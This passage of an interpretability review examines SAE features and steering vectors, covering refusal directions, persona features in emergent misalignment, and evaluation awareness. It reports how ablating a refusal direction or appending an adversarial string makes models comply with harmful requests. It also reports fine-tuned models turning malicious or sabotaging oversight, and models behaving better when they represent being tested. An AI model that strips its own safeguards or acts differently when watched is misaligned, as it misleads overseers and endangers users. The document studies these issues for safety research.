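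In all 18 cases, the SAE's features also interacted less than random mixtures of the same 16 contributions, though in a few cases the difference was tiny. For verb agreement in Mistral, the unexplained share was 2.2% for the features and 12.0% for the mixtures. The mixtures had the same total and spanned the same space, so this is some evidence that the individual directions are meaningful units in the later layers' computation, which the standard SAE tests do not establish well.

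The effects of steering several features together were much less predictable. Ma and colleagues took 16 published features for improving Llama 3.1 8B's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in 14 subjects, and tried 1,024 combinations. A model of the features' individual effects left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained, and adding interactions between pairs reduced this to 39%. In chemistry, the unexplained share fell from 92% to 57%, but it rose in five subjects, including law, where it went from 77% to 93%. The model with pairs has 137 coefficients fitted to 512 combinations, so it may have fitted noise in those five subjects.

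This test differs from the removals in ways that could explain the larger interactions. Each of the 16 features is at a different layer, so adding an earlier one changes the activations that the later ones are added to. Accuracy also has a threshold, because it changes only when the model's preferred answer does. For the same reasons, knowing that several features each raise refusals a little isn't enough to predict how much they would raise them together.

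Reconstruction quality was a poor guide to whether the effects of removing features would add up, at least at one layer of Gemma 3 1B. Using six SAEs at that layer, Ma and colleagues checked how often the sum of individual effects wrongly predicted whether a removal would raise or lower a behaviour's score. For three behaviours, these mistakes had a rank correlation of 0.27 to 0.43 with the unexplained share, but only −0.11 to −0.01 with the SAE's reconstruction error. This is partly a consequence of the method, which leaves the reconstruction error in the activation during every removal, so whatever the SAE misses can't directly spoil the prediction. Reconstruction quality may still matter for explaining the behaviour as a whole.

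### The same feature in different contexts

The effect of removing a feature can also change from prompt to prompt. Hoang and colleagues measured this by removing one feature at a time and recording the change in the scores of all possible next words:

Δ = scores(x̂ without the feature) − scores(x̂)

At the layer where a feature is removed, the change always points along the feature's decoder direction. Later layers may turn it into a different change at the output on each prompt. If the output changes point the same way on every prompt, the average cosine similarity between them is close to 1.

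They applied this to features involved in recalling which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 features with at least eight usable prompts across the three SAEs, only 25 had effects in a single consistent direction. Another 14% to 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects with some simpler structure, usually a few directions shared between prompts. The 239 features for the prompt-defined tasks were even less regular. Of these, 159 fitted none of the patterns, 74 had diffuse effects, three had effects in a consistent direction, and three had effects confined to a few directions.

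A working feature should produce some of this variation. For example, a feature that helps to copy the previous answer must raise the score of "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another. Hoang and colleagues also acknowledge that the cutoffs for what counts as consistent are a matter of choice. Δ covers the whole vocabulary, so two effects can point in quite different directions overall while both making a refusal less likely. Measuring how the probability of refusing changes on each prompt would be more relevant to a claim about refusal.

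The finding limits what a test on one set of prompts can establish. A feature might be necessary for refusing requests about weapons but have no effect on refusals of requests about self-harm, even if it is active on both. Averaging over prompts would hide this difference, as it does for steering vectors whose effect reverses on some inputs. All of these measurements come from one layer of one small model, so it is not known how common such variation is in other layers or models.

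### Paths that the model does not normally use

Both adding and removing a direction can work for a reason that has little to do with the model's usual computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They study patching, which replaces the component of one prompt's activation along a direction u with the component from another prompt:

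x_B′ = x_B + (uᵀx_A − uᵀx_B)u

The simplest case is a tiny network that copies its input. An input x produces three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first value is disconnected because the output does not use it. The second is dormant because it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output.

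The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected value h₁ with the dormant value h₂ and leaves out h₃. Patching along it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 5. The intervention succeeds completely even though h₃ is still 1, because the difference in h₁ between the two runs determines how far the patch moves along the direction, and that movement activates h₂.

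Projecting out a direction can mislead in the same way. Removing this direction from (x, 0, x) leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output becomes 0 for every input. The direction looks sufficient under patching and necessary under removal, even though the unmodified network copies its input to its output through h₃.

Makelov and colleagues report a similar case in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John giving something to someone, the model predicts "Mary" as the next word, and it does so partly by tracking which name came first. They trained one direction in the hidden values of a feed-forward block and another in the residual stream to make the model act as if the names were in the other order. They then patched each direction, the direction without its disconnected part, and the entire activation. The figures show how much the model's preference for the correct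 name fell:

| Patch | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model now prefers the wrong name on average. In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the whole block did not help. The residual-stream direction passed both checks.

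In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as ordinary facts about how networks represent information. Their strongest argument is that in the tiny network, the h₃ direction, which Makelov and colleagues treat as genuine, also has a disconnected part, since a change in h₃ can be offset by one in h₂. After removing that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so the h₃ direction fails the test too. They also note that the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in just 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. In a further experiment on recalling facts, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it might not work for any others.

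The reply shows that losing the effect when the disconnected part is removed does not prove that a direction is spurious. It is less convincing against the other check, patching all the hidden values. That patch works in the tiny network, where one of the hidden values really carries the input, but not in GPT-2's feed-forward block. The patch could still fail there if the block contained two real signals that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues consider that unlikely. The two groups largely agree on the practical question, since both found the information about name order in the residual stream and almost none in the feed-forward block.

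For steering vectors, the risk depends on how they are made. An added vector can act through a dormant direction without a disconnected part, because the researcher sets its strength directly. In the tiny network, adding (0, 1, 0) raises the output by 2 although h₂ never varies. The mean difference between inputs 5 and 1 is (4, 0, 4), which contains nothing along the dormant direction, because a difference between natural activations includes only what varies. But half of its squared length is in the disconnected value, and an SAE could use features to represent that half as readily as the other. Vectors optimised for their effect, such as the fitted task vectors or the vector for London, lack even this protection against dormant directions.

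SAE features are also trained to represent activations that occur, which makes a wholly dormant feature unlikely. But two features can contain components that cancel when both are active. For example, the network's hidden values (x, 0, x) are the sum of x(1, 1, 0) and x(0, −1, 1). Removing the first leaves an output of −x and removing the second leaves 2x, so each appears to have a large effect through h₂, which was zero before the removal. Keeping the reconstruction error would not help, because the reconstruction is perfect here. The sparsity penalty discourages this pair, since a single feature along (1, 0, 1) could represent the same values, but features with overlapping directions could cause milder versions of the problem.

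Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream, where most researchers steer, is less prone to the illusion. Everything that earlier layers contribute at a token position has to pass through it, and after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small they found no direction that leaves all later components unaffected. Removing a feature there can still lead to the opposite error, where a feature the model ordinarily relies on looks unnecessary, because they cite evidence that normally inactive components can take over when another one fails. Comparing the later layers' activations after a removal with those on prompts that naturally lack the behaviour would help detect both problems.

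## Naming the features behind refusal, persona traits and evaluation awareness

Researchers have used named directions and features to explain why models refuse requests, why some become malicious after narrow training, and how models act when they represent that someone is testing them. The explanations of refusal have been tested by far the most. Even for refusal, the strongest evidence concerns a direction whose meaning researchers haven't settled, and the evidence for named features is weaker.

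### Refusal as a single direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the mean difference in activations at every layer and at every token between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. They tested these vectors on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one that was best at both stopping refusals when projected out and causing them when added, without otherwise changing the model much. Their refusal direction is therefore the best of many mean differences, which is enough to show that such a direction exists, but a typical mean difference may do much worse.

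Projecting the direction out of the residual stream at every layer and token position tested whether it was necessary for refusal. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions then refused far fewer. Adding the vector at a single layer tested whether it was sufficient, and the models refused harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B answered that this information could be dangerous.

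They also made the removal permanent by editing the weights. If W is a matrix whose output goes into the residual stream and r is the refusal direction with length one, the edited matrix is

W′ = W − r rᵀW

and no part of the model can write anything along r. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, so the models evidently didn't stop refusing because the edit had broken them. TruthfulQA scores fell by 1 to 3.5 points, perhaps because that test includes misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to what models refuse to write.

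How well the edit worked depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. These are the shares of 159 harmful requests that the edited models fulfilled, according to an automatic classifier:

| Edited model | Default system prompt | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
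| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, and with it the 70B model fulfilled almost none of the requests even with its refusal direction removed. The direction is therefore necessary only under some conditions. Llama 2 must have another way to decline, or at least to avoid complying, that the guidelines trigger. Further analysis by Arditi and colleagues suggests that the prompt's wording doesn't fully explain the difference between the two families.

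These results don't depend on how complete an SAE is, because the experiments didn't use one. But finding a direction this way doesn't show what it represents. Arditi and colleagues call theirs the refusal direction because of what it does, and they acknowledge that it could represent harm, danger, or no concept that people have a word for.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" also reports evidence that doesn't involve changing the activations. Appending a particular string of text to a harmful request stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing. On 128 such requests, the activation at the last token normally aligned strongly with the refusal direction. Appending a random string of the same length left the alignment high, while the working string lowered it to about the level of harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contribute most to the direction also shifted their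 attention from the request to the string. This was one string in one small model, but it shows that alignment with the direction changes with the behaviour when nobody intervenes on the activations, which steering experiments can't show.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't dangerous. Joad and colleagues asked whether one direction covers these refusals too. They assembled 11 categories of prompt, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, incomplete questions, requests for things the model can't do, and questions that treat it as a person. One category came from XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts resembling dangerous ones. They computed a mean difference for each category in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

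In Gemma, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for crime and hate speech were nearly the same (0.92), but the direction for incomplete questions was almost perpendicular to the one for general safety (0.13). Small samples don't explain the low similarities, because fresh samples of 32 prompts on each side, drawn from the same category, gave directions with average similarities of 0.96 to 0.99.

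The directions could reflect subject rather than the reason for refusing, since requests for help with crimes are about crime. Joad and colleagues had a language model sort the prompts by subject, and every refusal category covered many subjects. They also rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite another kind of refusal, rebuilt the direction from the new prompts, and steered Gemma with it on 50 harmful requests. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals citing inability rose from 6 to 26. Of the other five rewrites, three raised safety-style refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, and two had no measurable effect. The researchers conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing. The one large change supports this, but the starting figures come from the unsteered model. Comparing these results with steering along the direction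 from the original prompts would better test what the rewriting changed.

Joad and colleagues then steered with all 11 directions on 200 test prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refuses half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones. In Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the benign ones. They describe this as a single control knob that makes the model refuse more of everything, whichever direction is used.

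Any two vectors seem to have the same effect, though, once the model refuses almost everything. The directions differ under weaker steering, which the paper covers in an appendix. At a strength of 60 instead of 100, the direction for incomplete questions made Gemma refuse 47% of the benign prompts, while the directions for crime and hate speech made it refuse all of them. The exact values should be read with caution, because the same table gives refusal rates of 20% to 29% on benign prompts at the weakest strength, well below the stated starting point of 50%. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete questions had no visible effect even in the main comparison, where the model refused 50% of harmful prompts and 47% of benign ones.

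The directions also changed how the model refused. When the model was asked a question about stealing money from an old lady, steering along the direction for incomplete questions made it reply that it couldn't understand and ask for more context. Steering along the direction for questions that treat the model as a person made it explain that it is an AI without feelings. A refusal rate counts both answers the same way, so two vectors can have equal recovered effects and still make the model respond in noticeably different ways.

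Removing directions gave less uniform results than adding them. For each model, Joad and colleagues collected harmful prompts from all the categories and measured how many refusals disappeared when they projected out one direction. They did this for each category's own direction and for directions built from a mixture of categories:

| Model | Directions from one category | Mixed direction, main result | Mixed direction, average of five random draws |
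|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0–14% | 81% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14–39% | 70% | 38% |
| Qwen 7B | 1–74% | 87% | 35% |

The claim of a shared refusal component is based on the main results, which match the best outcome in the appendix among several methods for choosing the prompts. For Qwen, the best method was to pick the set by hand. Random mixtures did much worse on average, and in Llama and Qwen they did no better than the best direction from a single category.

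Mixing categories makes sense in principle, because averaging over them cancels much of what is particular to each one. The best single direction removed most refusals in all three models, which fits Arditi and colleagues' claim, although the paper was written to qualify it. But in Gemma, the best mixture removed 97% of the safety refusals and only 41% of the others, so refusals of incomplete or impossible requests seem to depend partly on something else.

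In the table's test, the direction from general safety prompts removed only 2% of Gemma's refusals. But in another test, when Joad and colleagues projected out a direction derived from safety prompts, Gemma stopped refusing requests about crime and hate speech altogether, while 34% to 45% of its refusals in the four non-safety categories remained. The two tests may have used different directions or layers. Until someone explains the difference, neither result is a reliable estimate of how much Gemma's refusals depend on one direction.

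### A shared core of refusal features

To explain why different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues used SAEs for Gemma and Llama. They gave each feature the score

(share of refused harmful prompts on which it is active) − (share of answered benign prompts on which it is active)

and took the ten features with the highest scores in each category. The steering vector for a category is the plain average of those ten decoder directions.

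In Gemma, these vectors raised refusals to between 71% and 100% of harmful prompts and between 65% and 100% of benign ones. Llama's results were less consistent. Its crime vector made the model refuse 98% of benign prompts but only 59% of harmful ones, so it doesn't seem to control refusal in the same way. Joad and colleagues report that averages of random features had much weaker effects that didn't rise steadily with steering strength, but they give no figures for this control.

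The random control may also be flawed, because the refusal features may have produced a longer steering vector at the same nominal strength. The formula averages the feature directions without rescaling the result to a fixed length. The average of ten unit vectors has length 0.32 if they are perpendicular, but 0.61 if their pairwise cosine similarities are 0.3, and refusal features probably overlap more than random ones do. A stricter control would match the length of the vector and use features that are equally active on these prompts.

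Joad and colleagues report cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 between the mean differences and an SAE version of them, but they steered with a different vector. For each prompt, they built the SAE version by multiplying the decoder directions of the top refusal features by the features' strengths and adding the results. The steering vector ignores the strengths. With ten perpendicular features, one of strength 10 and nine of strength 1, the weighted sum and the plain average have a cosine similarity of 0.58. The steering vectors may therefore be much less similar to the mean differences than the SAE version is.

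Even for the weighted sum, a cosine similarity of 0.85 leaves 28% of the mean difference's squared length unexplained, and 0.97 leaves 6%. The remainder combines the error part with the unselected features, and we can't tell from its length how much of the refusal effect it produces.

The evidence for a shared core comes from longer lists of features. For each category, Joad and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring of the Gemma SAE's 16,384 features. At each of three layers, about 1,200 features appear on at least one of the 11 lists, and about 880 appear on all of them. Ten of the categories use the same pool of benign prompts, which could put the same features on every list. However, the XSTest category has its own benign prompts and its list overlaps with the others about as much, so the shared pool can't be the main reason for the overlap. The length of the lists is a bigger concern,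 because an SAE like this has perhaps a hundred features active at a token, so many of the 1,000 probably separate refused prompts from answered ones only slightly. The overlap among the ten features used for steering would be more relevant.

The features' names are less secure still. GPT-4 named each feature after seeing the 20 prompts that activated it most, and the names changed with the dataset:

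| Feature | All data | Requests beyond the model's abilities | Requests about crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | Commissioned public-harm communications | Unsupported modality request | – |
| 7137 | Missing-input/external-content requests | Translate/transcribe attached media | Malware and doxxing requests |

Joad and colleagues infer that features like 7137 are sensitive to context. A simpler possibility is that feature 7137 is active whenever the model is about to decline a request. Someone who saw only its top prompts from a dataset about crime would then describe it as a feature for crime. One could test this on prompts that cover the same subjects but that the model answers. A feature for malware should still be active on those prompts, while a feature for declining should not.

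The evidence for the shared core also comes from adding features. The paper's tables report removal results only for directions, and Joad and colleagues say they use their interventions to test whether directions are relevant, not to establish that refusal works through them. Two studies they cite suggest that the stronger claim would be hard to prove. Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent directions that can each mediate refusal. Prakash and colleagues found "hydra" features, which stay inactive until someone suppresses earlier features and could then keep the model refusing.

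### Persona features in GPT-4o

Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data, such as code with security holes, can make it behave maliciously in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this and called it emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied it at OpenAI, mainly in GPT-4o, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned the model on wrong answers in one field at a time, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly.

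They compared two models instead of two sets of prompts. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 44 prompts and encoded the middle-layer activations of both with the same SAE. For each feature, they subtracted its average strength in the original model from its average strength in the fine-tuned one. The average change in activation splits into a feature part and an error part, just as a steering vector does.

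The researchers first ranked the SAE's 2.1 million features by how much their activation increased, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000. They then steered GPT-4o with each of these, adjusting the steering strength so that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent, and kept the ten features that made it most malicious. Subtracting these ten directions reduced malicious answers in the fine-tuned models.

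The feature with the most influence on the behaviour, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", had only the tenth-largest increase. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examines the 200 features that changed most, in either direction, in several misaligned models. Most had no obvious connection to alignment and responded to things like the structure of the conversation or particular tokens. But features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became stronger in all the models, and features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became weaker. The study then steers with about 30 features per model, chosen partly by their descriptions. Wang and colleagues ranked features and tested their effects before interpreting them, so their choice depended less on whether a description sounded relevant.

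Evidence from outside the SAE also supports the persona explanation. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers, it sometimes described itself as a "bad boy" or used the names of well-known jailbreak characters in the reasoning it wrote before answering. An error in the SAE's dictionary couldn't have produced this result.

There is good evidence that persona features "control" emergent misalignment in the sense that adding them produces malicious answers and subtracting them suppresses such answers. It is less clear how much of the change from fine-tuning they account for. The selection method compares features with one another, not with the full change, so it can't measure how much of that change they reproduce. Subtracting a feature's direction from the fine-tuned model is also not quite the same as removing the feature, because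 a strong subtraction can suppress a malicious tendency that has another source.

The reconstruction error may matter more here than for refusal, because fine-tuning can create directions that the SAE was not trained on. Wang and colleagues trained the SAE on text from GPT-4o's original training data because they hypothesised that the important representations form at that stage. If that is wrong, the new directions would end up mostly in the reconstruction error. They support the hypothesis by arguing that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information, only a score for each answer, so a model that becomes broadly malicious this way probably already had suitable representations.

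*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this more directly. It extracts a set of persona directions from a model before any misaligned version of it exists, then tests whether they are sufficient for the behaviour, using matched random directions as a control. Extracting the directions first ensures that they aren't consequences of the misalignment, as features found in an already misaligned model may be. Even if these directions are sufficient, fine-tuning could still add new ones that are also sufficient.

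Anyone who wants to use persona features to prevent misalignment has to consider what the SAE fails to reconstruct. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tries to prevent emergent misalignment by blocking chosen SAE features during fine-tuning, while the SAE stays fixed. The method doesn't directly use reconstruction quality. Steering with a feature doesn't need a good reconstruction, but blocking is different because fine-tuning favours any change that improves the model's score. If a direction in the reconstruction error can improve the score as much as the blocked features could, fine-tuning can use that direction instead, and the SAE's features wouldn't show it.

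### Persona vectors from opposing instructions

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from mean differences for traits such as evil and sycophancy, then decomposes them into SAE features. Each is the difference in mean activations between two sets of answers from the same model, one given under a system prompt asking for the trait and the other under a prompt asking for its opposite. This needs no misaligned model, and it gives a full vector to compare single features with.

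The vector also contains the difference between the two instructions. Telling a model to be evil asks it to play a part, so a roleplay feature in the decomposition may come from the instruction rather than the trait. That is not enough reason to discard the feature, because *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* found that roleplay features also become stronger in misaligned models, where no prompt asks for a role. A control vector could be made by replacing the opposite instruction with a request to play a harmless character. Both sets of answers would then involve roleplay, and the subtraction would remove most of it. If the new vector still made the model malicious, roleplay in general would not be what produces the trait.

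Decomposing a trait vector can also reveal that one word covers several behaviours. Suppose the vector for evil contains features for insults, cruelty and hacking, and each raises the model's score on a test for evil. None of the three would be the feature for evil, and the full vector might score higher than each of them simply because the test rewards all three behaviours. A single feature might also match the full vector's overall score by making the model very insulting. Scoring the three behaviours separately would show whether a feature reproduces the vector's whole effect or only part of it.

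### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's internal representation that it is being tested. Safety tests are supposed to predict how a model behaves in ordinary use, so if it behaves well partly because it represents the situation as a test, the results will be too optimistic. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes one check for this, in which researchers used steering vectors and SAE features to suppress representations associated with evaluation awareness and looked for changes in the model's misbehaviour.

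Researchers can see a refusal in the model's answer, so they can check whether a steering vector causes it. But evaluation awareness shows in the text only when the model mentions it. Otherwise, researchers have to infer from other behaviour whether they suppressed evaluation awareness or something else.

The prompts for the mean difference are also harder to match. Test scenarios tend to be tidier and more dramatic than real conversations, and they often involve an ethical dilemma. A vector made from the difference between tests and real conversations will therefore include features for fiction, artificial-looking text and ethics. If suppressing that vector makes a model misbehave more, the cause may be that the model no longer represents the situation as a test, or that it represents the ethical problem more weakly. Using versions of the same dilemma that look more or less like a test would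 largely remove ethics from the difference.

Random vectors are an especially important control because misbehaviour is usually rare and disturbing a model can increase it. Suppose suppression raises the rate of misbehaviour from 2% to 8%. If random vectors of the same length give rates between 2% and 7%, the increase is very weak evidence about evaluation awareness. If they leave the rate at about 2%, the same increase is strong evidence that the suppressed direction matters.

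An unmeasured error part weakens a negative result more than a positive one. If misbehaviour rises well above its level in the random controls, the suppressed features matter even if the SAE missed half of what the model represents about testing. But if nothing changes, researchers can conclude that the model would behave equally well outside a test only if they suppressed nearly everything it represents about testing.

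Suppose a model behaves cautiously whenever its total signal for being tested is above 3. During a test the signal is 10, and the SAE's features carry 6 of that. Removing every relevant feature leaves a signal of 4 in the reconstruction error, so the model stays cautious. The researchers see no change and conclude that the model's caution doesn't depend on the test, even though it depends entirely on the test.

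Projecting out the full mean difference would be safer than removing features, because it also removes the average change in the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Researchers could then train a new classifier on the remaining activations to distinguish tests from ordinary conversations. If the classifier still succeeds, the information has survived in some other direction, and an unchanged rate of misbehaviour is weak evidence that recognising a test doesn't affect the model's behaviour. If it fails, the result is more reassuring, but only for the layer and the kinds of test it covers. Later layers could recompute the information from the prompt.

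### What one can claim from a partial account

A feature list that leaves out much of the vector can still suggest useful hypotheses. Wang and colleagues' procedure reduced 2.1 million features, too many to test by hand, to ten that people could examine. It also led to the toxic persona feature, which separated the misaligned models they studied from the aligned ones and sometimes became more active before ordinary tests detected any misalignment. Using the feature to predict misalignment doesn't depend on the size of the reconstruction error, because the feature only has to rise when something goes wrong, even if it is one of several causes or not a cause at all.

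This defence works for finding problems but not for ruling them out. When Wang and colleagues trained models that cheated on real coding tasks, the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. A monitor that checks only for a toxic persona might miss these changes. Similarly, a developer can use a list of refusal features to find a possible reason why a model declined a harmless request, but not to guarantee that the model will decline every dangerous one.

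The claims that people make about features range from modest to very strong, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Test it needs | What an unmeasured error part does to it |
|---|---|---|
| This feature is present in the vector. | Encode both sets of prompts and subtract. Check that the coefficient is larger than between random halves of one set. | Very little, though the coefficient may be too small if the SAE leaves some of the concept out. |
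| The feature means what its name suggests. | Check when it is active on varied text, including prompts on the same subject without the behaviour. | Very little. |
| These features make up most of the vector. | Add them at their actual coefficients and compare the sum with the full vector. | The claim can't be assessed, because the missing part could be large. |
| Adding the feature produces the behaviour. | Steer at about its natural strength and compare with other features at the same length. | Nothing, but the original vector may work in another way. |
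| These features are why the vector steers. | Steer with the full vector, the features at their actual coefficients, the other features, and the error part. | The error part may produce the same effect by itself. |
| The behaviour depends on these features. | Remove them, keep the reconstruction error, and compare with removing equally active features, on many kinds of prompt. | If the behaviour persists, the error may be carrying it. If researchers discard the error as well, they can't tell which removal stopped the behaviour. |
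| These features are what carries the behaviour. | Pass the tests above, and show that neither the other features nor the error part can produce the behaviour. | The claim remains unproven, however well the named features do. |
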